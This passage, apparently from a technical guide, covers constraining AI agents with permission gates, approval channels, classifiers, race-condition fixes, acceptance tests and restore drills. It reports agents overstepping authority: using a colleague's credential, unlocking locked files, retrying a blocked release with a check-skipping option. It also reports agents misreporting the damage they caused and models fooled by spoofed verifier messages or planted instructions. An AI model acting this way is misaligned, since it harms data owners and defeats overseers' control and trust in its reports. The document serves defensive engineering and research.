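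In 112 of the 140 wrong payments, the attacker typed a message that looked like it came from the tool that verifies recipients, and the model treated the recipient as already verified. This had no effect on the gate, which checked the recipient against the list and did not use the conversation.

The difference between 0.18% and zero is small, and one participant's session produced nearly half of the wrong payments. Five of the models made no wrong payments without the gate. Because many runs reused messages from the same session, Uchibeke gives an upper bound for wrong payments with the gate of 0.38% of sessions, the more cautious of his two estimates. All the runs were attacks in a simulated bank, so they don't show how often the gate would block an ordinary customer.

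The protection works only if the harness calls the gate every time, the gate's code is correct, nobody steals the signing key, and the policy is right. The March version also judged each call separately, so a series of permitted actions could add up to something the owner would have refused. For example, an agent allowed to delete one old file could delete a thousand, one call at a time.

The specification includes a third result, holding a call for approval, but the March implementation lacked it. Its refusals include a reason that the harness can pass on to the user. Millstone and colleagues' gate returns only a general failure, which reveals less about the rules to an attacker. If the agent is harmless, giving a reason is probably better, just as it is when describing a limit in the prompt.

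### Approval that an agent can't give itself

When a gate holds a call, a person must approve or reject it. As Crane argued after the PocketOS deletion, the agent must not be able to confirm the call itself, for example by adding a command's "yes to all" option or clicking a button in a browser it controls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a safety check blocked a software release and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

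The request for approval should therefore go to something the agent can't operate, such as an app on the engineer's phone. Millstone and colleagues require a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. In their design, an approval applies only to the stored request, and the approver can't alter that request or override a refusal by the data's owner. The agent also must not be able to edit the gate's rules, or it could remove the approval requirement.

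The gate should also generate the approval question shown to the engineer. If the agent writes it and has mistaken a production volume for a staging one, the question will describe a staging volume, and the engineer may well approve the action.

### What people notice in approval prompts

Many coding agents ask for approval before running a command, as OpenHands did in Qu and colleagues' first study. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

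Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. Auto mode, the classifier that can approve or block commands in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

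The testers became less careful as they answered more prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Early in a session, they stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

A second check by these testers would have added little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

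Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most of its plans. The testers worked in a specially built environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer with a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's own employees, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4%, so the high score probably doesn't come from indiscriminate blocking.

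The finding about human reviewers doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. Even if developers at work were four times as careful as the testers, they would still miss nearly half of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Actions the user had not explicitly requested caused harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

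This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be lower there even if the risk were the same.

### How the automatic classifier works

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which is a language model. In the version Anthropic describes, the classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it then reasons through the case more carefully.

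The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps arguments for an action, whether from the agent or from a hostile web page it has read, out of the classifier's input. The default rules block mass deletion of cloud storage and searches for usable credentials, among other things. The rule against credential searches is relevant to PocketOS, where the agent used a token from an unrelated file.

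When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

The earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

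*Measuring the Permission Gate* describes an independent test of an early version of Claude Code's auto mode. The tasks made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go to achieve it. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%). This was partly because only 160 of the 253 recorded actions were of the kind that goes to the classifier. Among those 160, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions.

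Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and these tasks were harder than most daily work. The 11% miss rate in the experiment with testers comes from clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to recognise. A company can't expect either figure to apply to its own agents.

The classifier still misses 11% of dangerous commands, so it is not a hard limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. A fixed rule should therefore refuse or hold deletions of production data, and the classifier can handle the many commands that no rule covers.

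### When to ask and what to show

Anthropic's advice to review important changes is hard to follow if people stop only one dangerous command in seven. People in the experiment were less likely to catch dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, which suggests that a company should ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and one a week is irreversible, this rule cuts the prompts in a working week from as many as 1,000 to one. Where a provider delays deletions, the gate can let an agent mark unused data for deletion without asking, because somebody can still restore it.

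But fewer prompts won't be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt also has to make the danger obvious. A raw API request contains an identifier that means nothing to most readers, so the gate should show what it found when it looked the identifier up:

```
Delete storage volume "bookings-db" (vol-7f3a)?

Environment:    PRODUCTION
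In use by:      live booking site, last write 40 seconds ago
Effect:         site stops; all bookings and backups are lost
Can be undone:  no
Agent's task:   clear out unused staging storage
```

An engineer who knows nothing about the command can still see that the agent's task is in staging and the volume is in production. The system should refuse the action unless the engineer approves it, so that a distracted engineer who does nothing causes only a delay.

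Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to other kinds of question. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. None of these studies tested whether rare, detailed prompts lead people to stop more dangerous actions, so the rule is a reasonable inference from them and still needs testing.

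### Reviewing changes in batches

A company can also collect changes and review them together. In Railway's dashboard, adding a service, changing a setting or removing a database creates a staged change, which has no effect until somebody deploys the batch. Before deploying, the user can review a diff, which compares the project before and after the changes, and discard individual items. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent stages all its destructive operations for review.

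Batching lets a person review ten changes together instead of answering ten separate prompts, and see how the changes fit together. A reviewer who sees that a new database already has the data can understand why the agent is removing the old one, which would look much more alarming on its own. Reviewers can also miss a deletion among the routine edits in a long batch, so the diff should list deletions first and show what each one destroys.

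Staging protects only changes that go through it, so it did not cover the PocketOS agent's direct API request. An agent that can both prepare and deploy a batch of changes can also skip the review, so its token should only let it prepare them.

### When the target changes after the check

Some time always passes between a check and the action, so the facts can change before the action runs. Suppose an agent asks at 14:00 to delete a volume, and the gate finds that no service uses it. At 14:10 a colleague attaches the volume to the live booking site. At 14:20 an engineer, relying on the 14:00 check, approves the deletion of a volume that is now in use. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Zhou and Zhang describe a wider form of the problem, in which a delayed operation can outlast the conditions under which somebody approved it.

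Rashidi classes a flaw in the Claude Code harness itself as the same kind of race. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

To prevent this, the approval should apply to the volume's permanent identifier, because somebody could give its name to another volume, and to its state at the time of the check, for example version 17. The gate should then look the volume up again just before the deletion and cancel if anything has changed. The volume could still change in the brief gap between the second lookup and the deletion. The provider can close this gap by checking the version and deleting the volume in one indivisible step, which goes ahead only if the volume is still at version 17.

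*PACE* (2026), a proposed gate for agents, includes similar protection. It rejects an approval that refers to an outdated state. Before sending a request, it confirms that the configuration hasn't changed and locks it, so others have to wait to change it. The lock doesn't cover everything that running programs may change, so part of the race remains.

File paths need the same care, because a link can make a path lead to a different folder by the time a deletion runs. Zhou and Zhang's ZTAC system identifies the actual file or other object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks during the operation that the target is still the same object.

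If a service offers no conditional deletion, a short expiry time on approvals leaves less time for a resource to change between approval and deletion, though it still could. A batch of staged changes can also go out of date. If an engineer reviews it on Monday and deploys it on Thursday, the system should compare it with production again before deployment and request a new review if the affected resources have changed.

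### When one approval runs more than once

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single approval can lead to two payments. A user approves a $500 transfer, and the agent receives a token that works once. The bank makes the transfer, but its reply gets lost, so the agent treats the transfer as failed and tries again. If the issuer records only that the first token was used, it may issue a second one for the same approval, and the bank pays another $500.

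Retrying some deletions can remove more than the engineer approved. If an engineer approves "delete the oldest log archive" and the agent retries because the reply to its first request was lost, the second request deletes the next-oldest archive. Naming the exact archive in the approval prevents this, because the repeated request finds nothing to delete. Being this specific doesn't prevent duplicate payments, because the bank can make two identical transfers.

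Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials in which an agent couldn't tell whether a high-risk action had succeeded, and the agents frequently requested the same action again. The remedy is to count how often each approval has been used, instead of tracking only the tokens:

1. When a person approves an action, the gate saves a record of the exact action, the confirmation and the number of times the action may run, normally once. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, the gate returns this record and doesn't create another.
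2. Before sending the request, the gate changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step. If two copies of the agent try at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. The gate sends the request with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry. A service that supports such keys carries out the first request and answers any repeat with the original result.
4. When the service confirms the action, the gate changes the record to "committed".

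If the gate restarts after the second step, it finds the "prepared" record and retries with the same key. The gate has to write the record to disk before it sends the request. *PACE* explains that if the record existed only in memory, a crash could erase it after the request had gone out. The restarted gate would then have no record of the request and might repeat an irreversible action.

Xu and colleagues built this as a system called CapLease and compared it with an ordinary server that kept the same records. Both prevented the repeats, but single-use tokens alone did not. The protection therefore comes from the permanent record, so a company can get it without a new kind of token.

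Restoring an agent's files and conversation to an earlier point can also make a used approval look unused, if the approval was stored with them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep approvals and their counts in a separate store that the agent can't change, and leave that store out of any rollback.

Many services don't support idempotency keys. For these services, the gate can ensure it starts an approved action only once, but it can't safely retry if the reply is lost. It should first query the service to check whether the action took place. If the query can't establish that, a person should decide whether to retry.

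## Testing the limits and recovering when they fail

At PocketOS and, by Amazon's account, in the Kiro outage, a credential allowed more than its owner expected. An acceptance test could have exposed both mistakes before an agent did. In such a test, the tester tries everything the agent must not be able to do and records what happens.

A person or an ordinary script should send these requests, because an agent might decline to send a destructive one and so hide a missing permission check.

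### The acceptance test

Some of the tests delete data, so the tester needs a throwaway account with a copy of the system, and tokens with the same permissions as the agent's real ones. A copied folder isn't enough. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that tested a suspicious program on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The program left ten junk files in the real workspace because nothing restricted where it could write.

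| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Try each forbidden operation with each of the agent's credentials, through every interface | The service refuses, and the target still exists | The credential is too broad, or one interface skips the check |
| Send the same requests with an administrator's credential | They succeed | The requests were faulty, so the earlier refusals prove nothing |
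| With each staging credential, try to delete an empty decoy volume in the production account | Refusal | A staging credential works in production |
| Follow every address, link and resource identifier in the staging settings | Each leads to a staging resource | The two environments share something |
| Delete a sample table as the agent, then restore it as a person | Every row comes back | The deletion window or the backups don't cover this data |
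| As the agent, try to purge the sample, shorten the window and delete a backup | Three refusals | One mistake can destroy both the data and the means of recovery |
| As the agent, try to turn off deletion protection, edit the gate's rules and approve its own request | Three refusals | The agent can lift its own limits |
| Use an expired token, then one with altered permissions | Two refusals | The service doesn't check tokens properly |
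| Stop the gate, then send a request it normally allows | Nothing runs | Requests go through unchecked whenever the gate crashes |
| Give the agent its normal task | It finishes | The permissions are too narrow, and somebody will soon widen them |

The administrator's requests are easy to leave out, but they matter because a request can fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) planted hostile instructions in text that five small models read during simulated office tasks. The models responded with 2,054 requests outside the task's scope. He submitted each request once with a broad token and again under three set-ups that limited the operation and resource. The limited set-ups rejected all 2,054, while the broad token let 1,649 through. The other 405 failed even without a limit on scope, and without this comparison he might have credited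 the limits with preventing them.

Testers should base the list of forbidden operations on what the company can't tolerate losing rather than on the policy under test. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions, notes that a monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. If testers copy the list from the policy, any rule missing from the policy will also be missing from the test.

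The list should also include tricky versions of each request. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) sets such a test for agents that attack clients' systems with permission. The harness must refuse a permitted address that redirects to a forbidden one, a forbidden network address written in an unusual format, and an attempt to widen the scope during the session.

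These tests find permissions that the company has forbidden, but not unnecessary ones that look harmless. *Aletheia* (2026) looks for unnecessary permissions by removing one and running the task again. If the task still succeeds, the permission was probably unnecessary. A single run can be misleading, because the agent may need the permission only when something goes wrong. *CreepScope* (2026) adds that a permission can be excessive in three ways: the task never needs it, the agent gets it too early, or the agent keeps it too long. Removing permissions one at a time finds only those the task never needs.

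### What a clean result proves

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so a company that runs 10,000 sessions could still expect up to about 100 failures.

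The rule suits anything that varies from one run to the next, such as an agent's choices or a gate that relies on a language model. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model label 20 tools ten times each by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting something. The ten tools that were easy to classify kept the same labels on every run. Five of the ten difficult ones received different labels on different runs, which testing each tool once would have missed.

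The rule of three assumes independent attempts, and repeats of one prompt are only partly independent. Hagverdiyev ran each of his 128 attack scenarios ten times with each model, and he warns that zero harmful executions does not guarantee the same result on unseen tasks. If each scenario counts as one independent case, the rule gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the rate of harmful executions, and only for tasks like the ones he wrote.

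A token's permissions don't vary in this way. If the service refuses a request once, it will refuse the same request 300 times, so the tester learns more from 300 different requests. Suppose an agent has five credentials and the company forbids 24 operations, which makes 120 combinations, and the service wrongly permits one of them. A tester who tries a single combination 300 times will probably pick one that the service correctly refuses and learn nothing about the rest. Picking a combination at random 300 times would still miss the faulty one 8% of the time, since (119/120)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08. Trying each combination once takes 120 requests and always finds it.

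The test result holds only until somebody changes a permission, a gate rule or the provider's API. The test should therefore be a script that runs after every such change and also on a schedule, because providers don't always announce API changes.

### Restore drills

Restoring one sample table shows that recovery is possible. A restore drill rebuilds the whole service as if it were gone and measures how much data the company would lose and how long the service would be down. The targets for these two measures are the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective.

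Suppose the sailing-club company copies its database to a separate account at 02:00 every night. It runs a drill in which an agent has supposedly deleted the database at 16:30. The last copy is 14.5 hours old, and at six bookings an hour the company would lose 87 bookings. The recovery goes like this:

| Step | Time taken | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | 20 minutes | 16:50 |
| The engineer finds a colleague who can log in to the backup account | 25 minutes | 17:15 |
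| The 200 GB copy loads into a new database | 2 hours | 19:15 |
| The engineer checks the data and reconnects the app | 35 minutes | 19:50 |

The service is down for 3 hours and 20 minutes. A deletion just before 02:00 would have been worse, because the company would have lost nearly a full day of bookings.

Reducing data loss and reducing downtime need different remedies. If the company also sends the database's log of changes to the backup account every five minutes, it will lose at most about five minutes of bookings, but the service will still be down for more than three hours. A standby database that copies production continuously would shorten the outage after a hardware fault, but not after a deletion, because it would copy the deletion too.

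A recovery drill should be timed from the deletion, not from the start of the restore, because at PocketOS the wait before the restore was far longer than the restore itself. Preferably, someone who didn't set up the backups should run the drill. They should not use the production credentials, because those may no longer work in a real incident.

### What to do first in a live incident

The order of the response matters because some steps destroy what others need.

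1. **Revoke the credentials.** Closing the agent's window may not stop a command that is already running, as the Claude Code user who lost 116 GB discovered. The engineer should revoke every credential the agent could read, including any tokens it created, and end open database sessions.
2. **Suspend purging.** The purge job has its own credential, so it continues after the agent has lost access. If the provider doesn't let customers pause purging, the engineer should restore the data now and deal with the logs afterwards.
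3. **Preserve the logs.** The engineer copies the agent's session, the harness's log and the provider's log to a place that the restore won't touch. Returning a machine to an earlier state can erase the record of what happened on it.
4. **Restore.** The data goes into a new database, and the damaged one stays as evidence and as a fallback. Scheduled jobs should stay off at first. A copy from 02:00 lists the morning's reminders as unsent and its payments as uncollected, so the app might email every customer again or charge them twice.
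5. **Reconcile with outside records.** The payment processor, the email service and customers' own confirmations show what happened after the last copy. If the processor lists 84 payments since 02:00, the company can rebuild 84 of the 87 lost bookings and has to ask customers about the others.

If the company uses an agent for the repair, it should start a new session. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which engineers had undone an agent's work, but the server running the model still held calculations from the abandoned attempt. Those calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

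### Why the agent's report isn't enough

An agent can overstate or understate the damage it caused. Replit's agent wrongly said a rollback was impossible, and Claude Code told a user who had lost most of his files that there was no damage. Incident responders should compare the number of rows or files with the number in the last copy and look up the agent's requests in the provider's log.

A separate audit record makes this much easier. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write one at every step, since the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In their design, each record contains:

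- the time, the session and the step
- which component acted, on whose behalf, and under which permission or approval
- how many times that approval has already been used
- the exact request, and the source of the text it was based on
- the checks that ran and what they decided
- for a rollback, the exact snapshots that somebody restored

Each record also contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous record. Altering or removing a record leaves a mismatch in the chain. The agent must not have permission to change the store that holds the records.

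Of these items, ordinary logs most often lack the source of the text. At PocketOS, it could have shown where the agent got the production volume's identifier. The record should also include what compaction dropped from a long session. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite, ConPACT, in which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set.

They tested their design on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as an approval reused after a rollback. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, and the full records revealed 98.3%. Neither raised a false alarm on the other 120 runs. The records were designed to reveal these kinds of faults, so they would probably catch a smaller share in a real incident. They take up about half a megabyte per thousand steps. The full text behind them may contain passwords or customers' details, so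 it needs a store with its own access limits.

### Harm that correct limits allow

Even if every test in the table succeeds, the agent can still do damage, because its permissions allow some harmful actions. In Leong's sandbox trials, for example, agents deleted files that their tokens allowed them to delete but their owner wanted to keep.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples in which the agent ran exactly the command the user had asked for: a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code, and a database migration that also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both. The paper's system first runs a command in a sandbox and reports what changed. For the migration, it reported that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB and blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. The median decision took 3.2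 seconds. However, few companies have a realistic copy of every outside service on which to do a trial run.

A series of small changes is harder to catch because each one looks normal. Suppose an agent may delete expired bookings, usually about five an hour, and a wrong date makes it treat 3,000 current bookings as expired. With a rate limit of 20 deletions an hour, if the error starts at 18:00 and nobody checks until 09:00, the agent will have deleted 300. A daily limit of 40, after which the gate refuses everything until a person has checked, keeps the loss to 40 if the day's count starts at 18:00. If the count resets at midnight without that check, the loss is 80.

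The program that keeps the count must store a record of earlier requests. Agenra supports such quotas and counts every attempt it admits, even if the outcome is unknown. This is safer because a deletion may have succeeded even though its reply was lost. *Tether* (2026) monitors programs at the operating-system level, so it can evaluate a shell script by its effects. Its rules can depend on earlier events, but action counts and rate limits are still future work.

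Spending caps work similarly if they are enforced before the purchase. An alert based on the bill may come too late. If an agent starts 50 servers at $30 an hour each and the charges appear eight hours later, the company has already spent $12,000. A limit of five servers would have kept that to $1,200.

Limits on quantity protect least against disclosure. An agent that answers customers' questions has to read their records, and it can put a detail from one customer's record into a reply to another. Even one disclosure may be serious, so a cap of 20 an hour gives little protection. A cap does help against bulk leaks if it counts rows rather than requests, because a single query can return 40,000 customers' records. To guard against smaller leaks, the company has to give the agent fewer columns to read or limit where it can send text.

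Anomaly alerts can catch some actions that nobody thought to forbid. Rashidi describes Agent-Sentry, which learns what an agent normally does from past runs and flags departures from it. It stopped 94.3% of the planted-instruction attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. At the same rates, a company with 150 sessions a day would see about seven harmless ones stopped, and the people who handle those alerts might soon approve them without much thought. If an agent has always deleted a little too much, the system will treat that as normal too.

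### Whether anyone has tested limits on overeager agents

Most of the evidence for external limits comes from testing them against attacks. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's July 2026 survey, only one measures overeager actions, which involve no attacker. None of the access-control papers tests its mechanism against overeager actions.

Rashidi's explanation is that a permission specifies whether an agent may ever do something, not whether the user wants it done now. An overeager agent often already has the permission it misuses. As an experiment, he proposes replaying the overeager actions that Qu and colleagues recorded in their first benchmark against a system such as PORTICO and counting how many it refuses.

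The survey also found that nobody had compared sandboxes with permission systems on the same test, so a company can't tell which stops more or whether it needs both. The designers of these defences also hadn't tested them against the tricks that defeat most published lists of forbidden commands. Rashidi acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive and that he inferred gaps in the research partly from which papers don't cite each other.

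Later studies have filled part of the gap on overeager actions, though two of them measure the behaviour without testing any limits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious text (17.6%). Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference. The researchers left out access controls so that agents could overstep.

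In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had one model play the user in continuations of real coding sessions and steer another model, the agent, into situations where it could overstep its authority. In one situation, which resembles PocketOS, the service rejects the agent's credential, and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. In another, the agent had to edit a file that the system had locked, but it was able to unlock the file itself. When written instructions prohibited this, two of the three models stopped doing it, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued. Because an agent can bypass a lock it is able to remove, just as it can ignore an instruction, the acceptance test includes attempts to lift the limits.

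Yan tested limits on unrequested actions with 113 people supervising a simulated assistant that went beyond its task seven times a day. One group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. However, people chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules and "ask" for 114, and when the system asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who had to approve every action. The assistant followed a script, and some of its extra actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The study is therefore better evidence of how people use such rules than of how well software enforces them.

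*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to what Rashidi wanted. It generated unnecessary tool calls for 97 harmless tasks and recorded whether five existing defences would allow them. In one task, the agent has to raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct update but also three updates with wrong amounts. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, refused all four, including the correct one. This single example isn't enough to rank the defences. Across all the tasks, two defences that left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open differed by 37 percentage points in how many tasks the agent finished. A low rate of successful attacks therefore doesn't show that a defence grants only the access a task needs.

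A generator wrote those calls, so Ajar measures what a defence would permit, not what an overeager agent would try. Hagverdiyev replayed requests from real models, but the models had made them after reading hostile instructions. The earlier test of Claude Code's auto mode on ambiguous tasks had no attacker, but it covers only one product's gate, as *SteerBench-Work* (2026) points out. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that neither designs that separate trusted from untrusted text nor checks during a run have been tested in real software repositories, where ordinary documentation is full of commands.

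A service with a correct scope check will refuse an out-of-scope request whether an attacker, a user or an overeager model prompted it, so Hagverdiyev's result should also apply to out-of-scope requests from overeager models. Nobody has measured how many overeager actions fall outside the permissions that companies actually grant. A company can estimate this for its own agents by going through old session logs, marking the actions nobody asked for, and resending those requests in the throwaway account with the new token.
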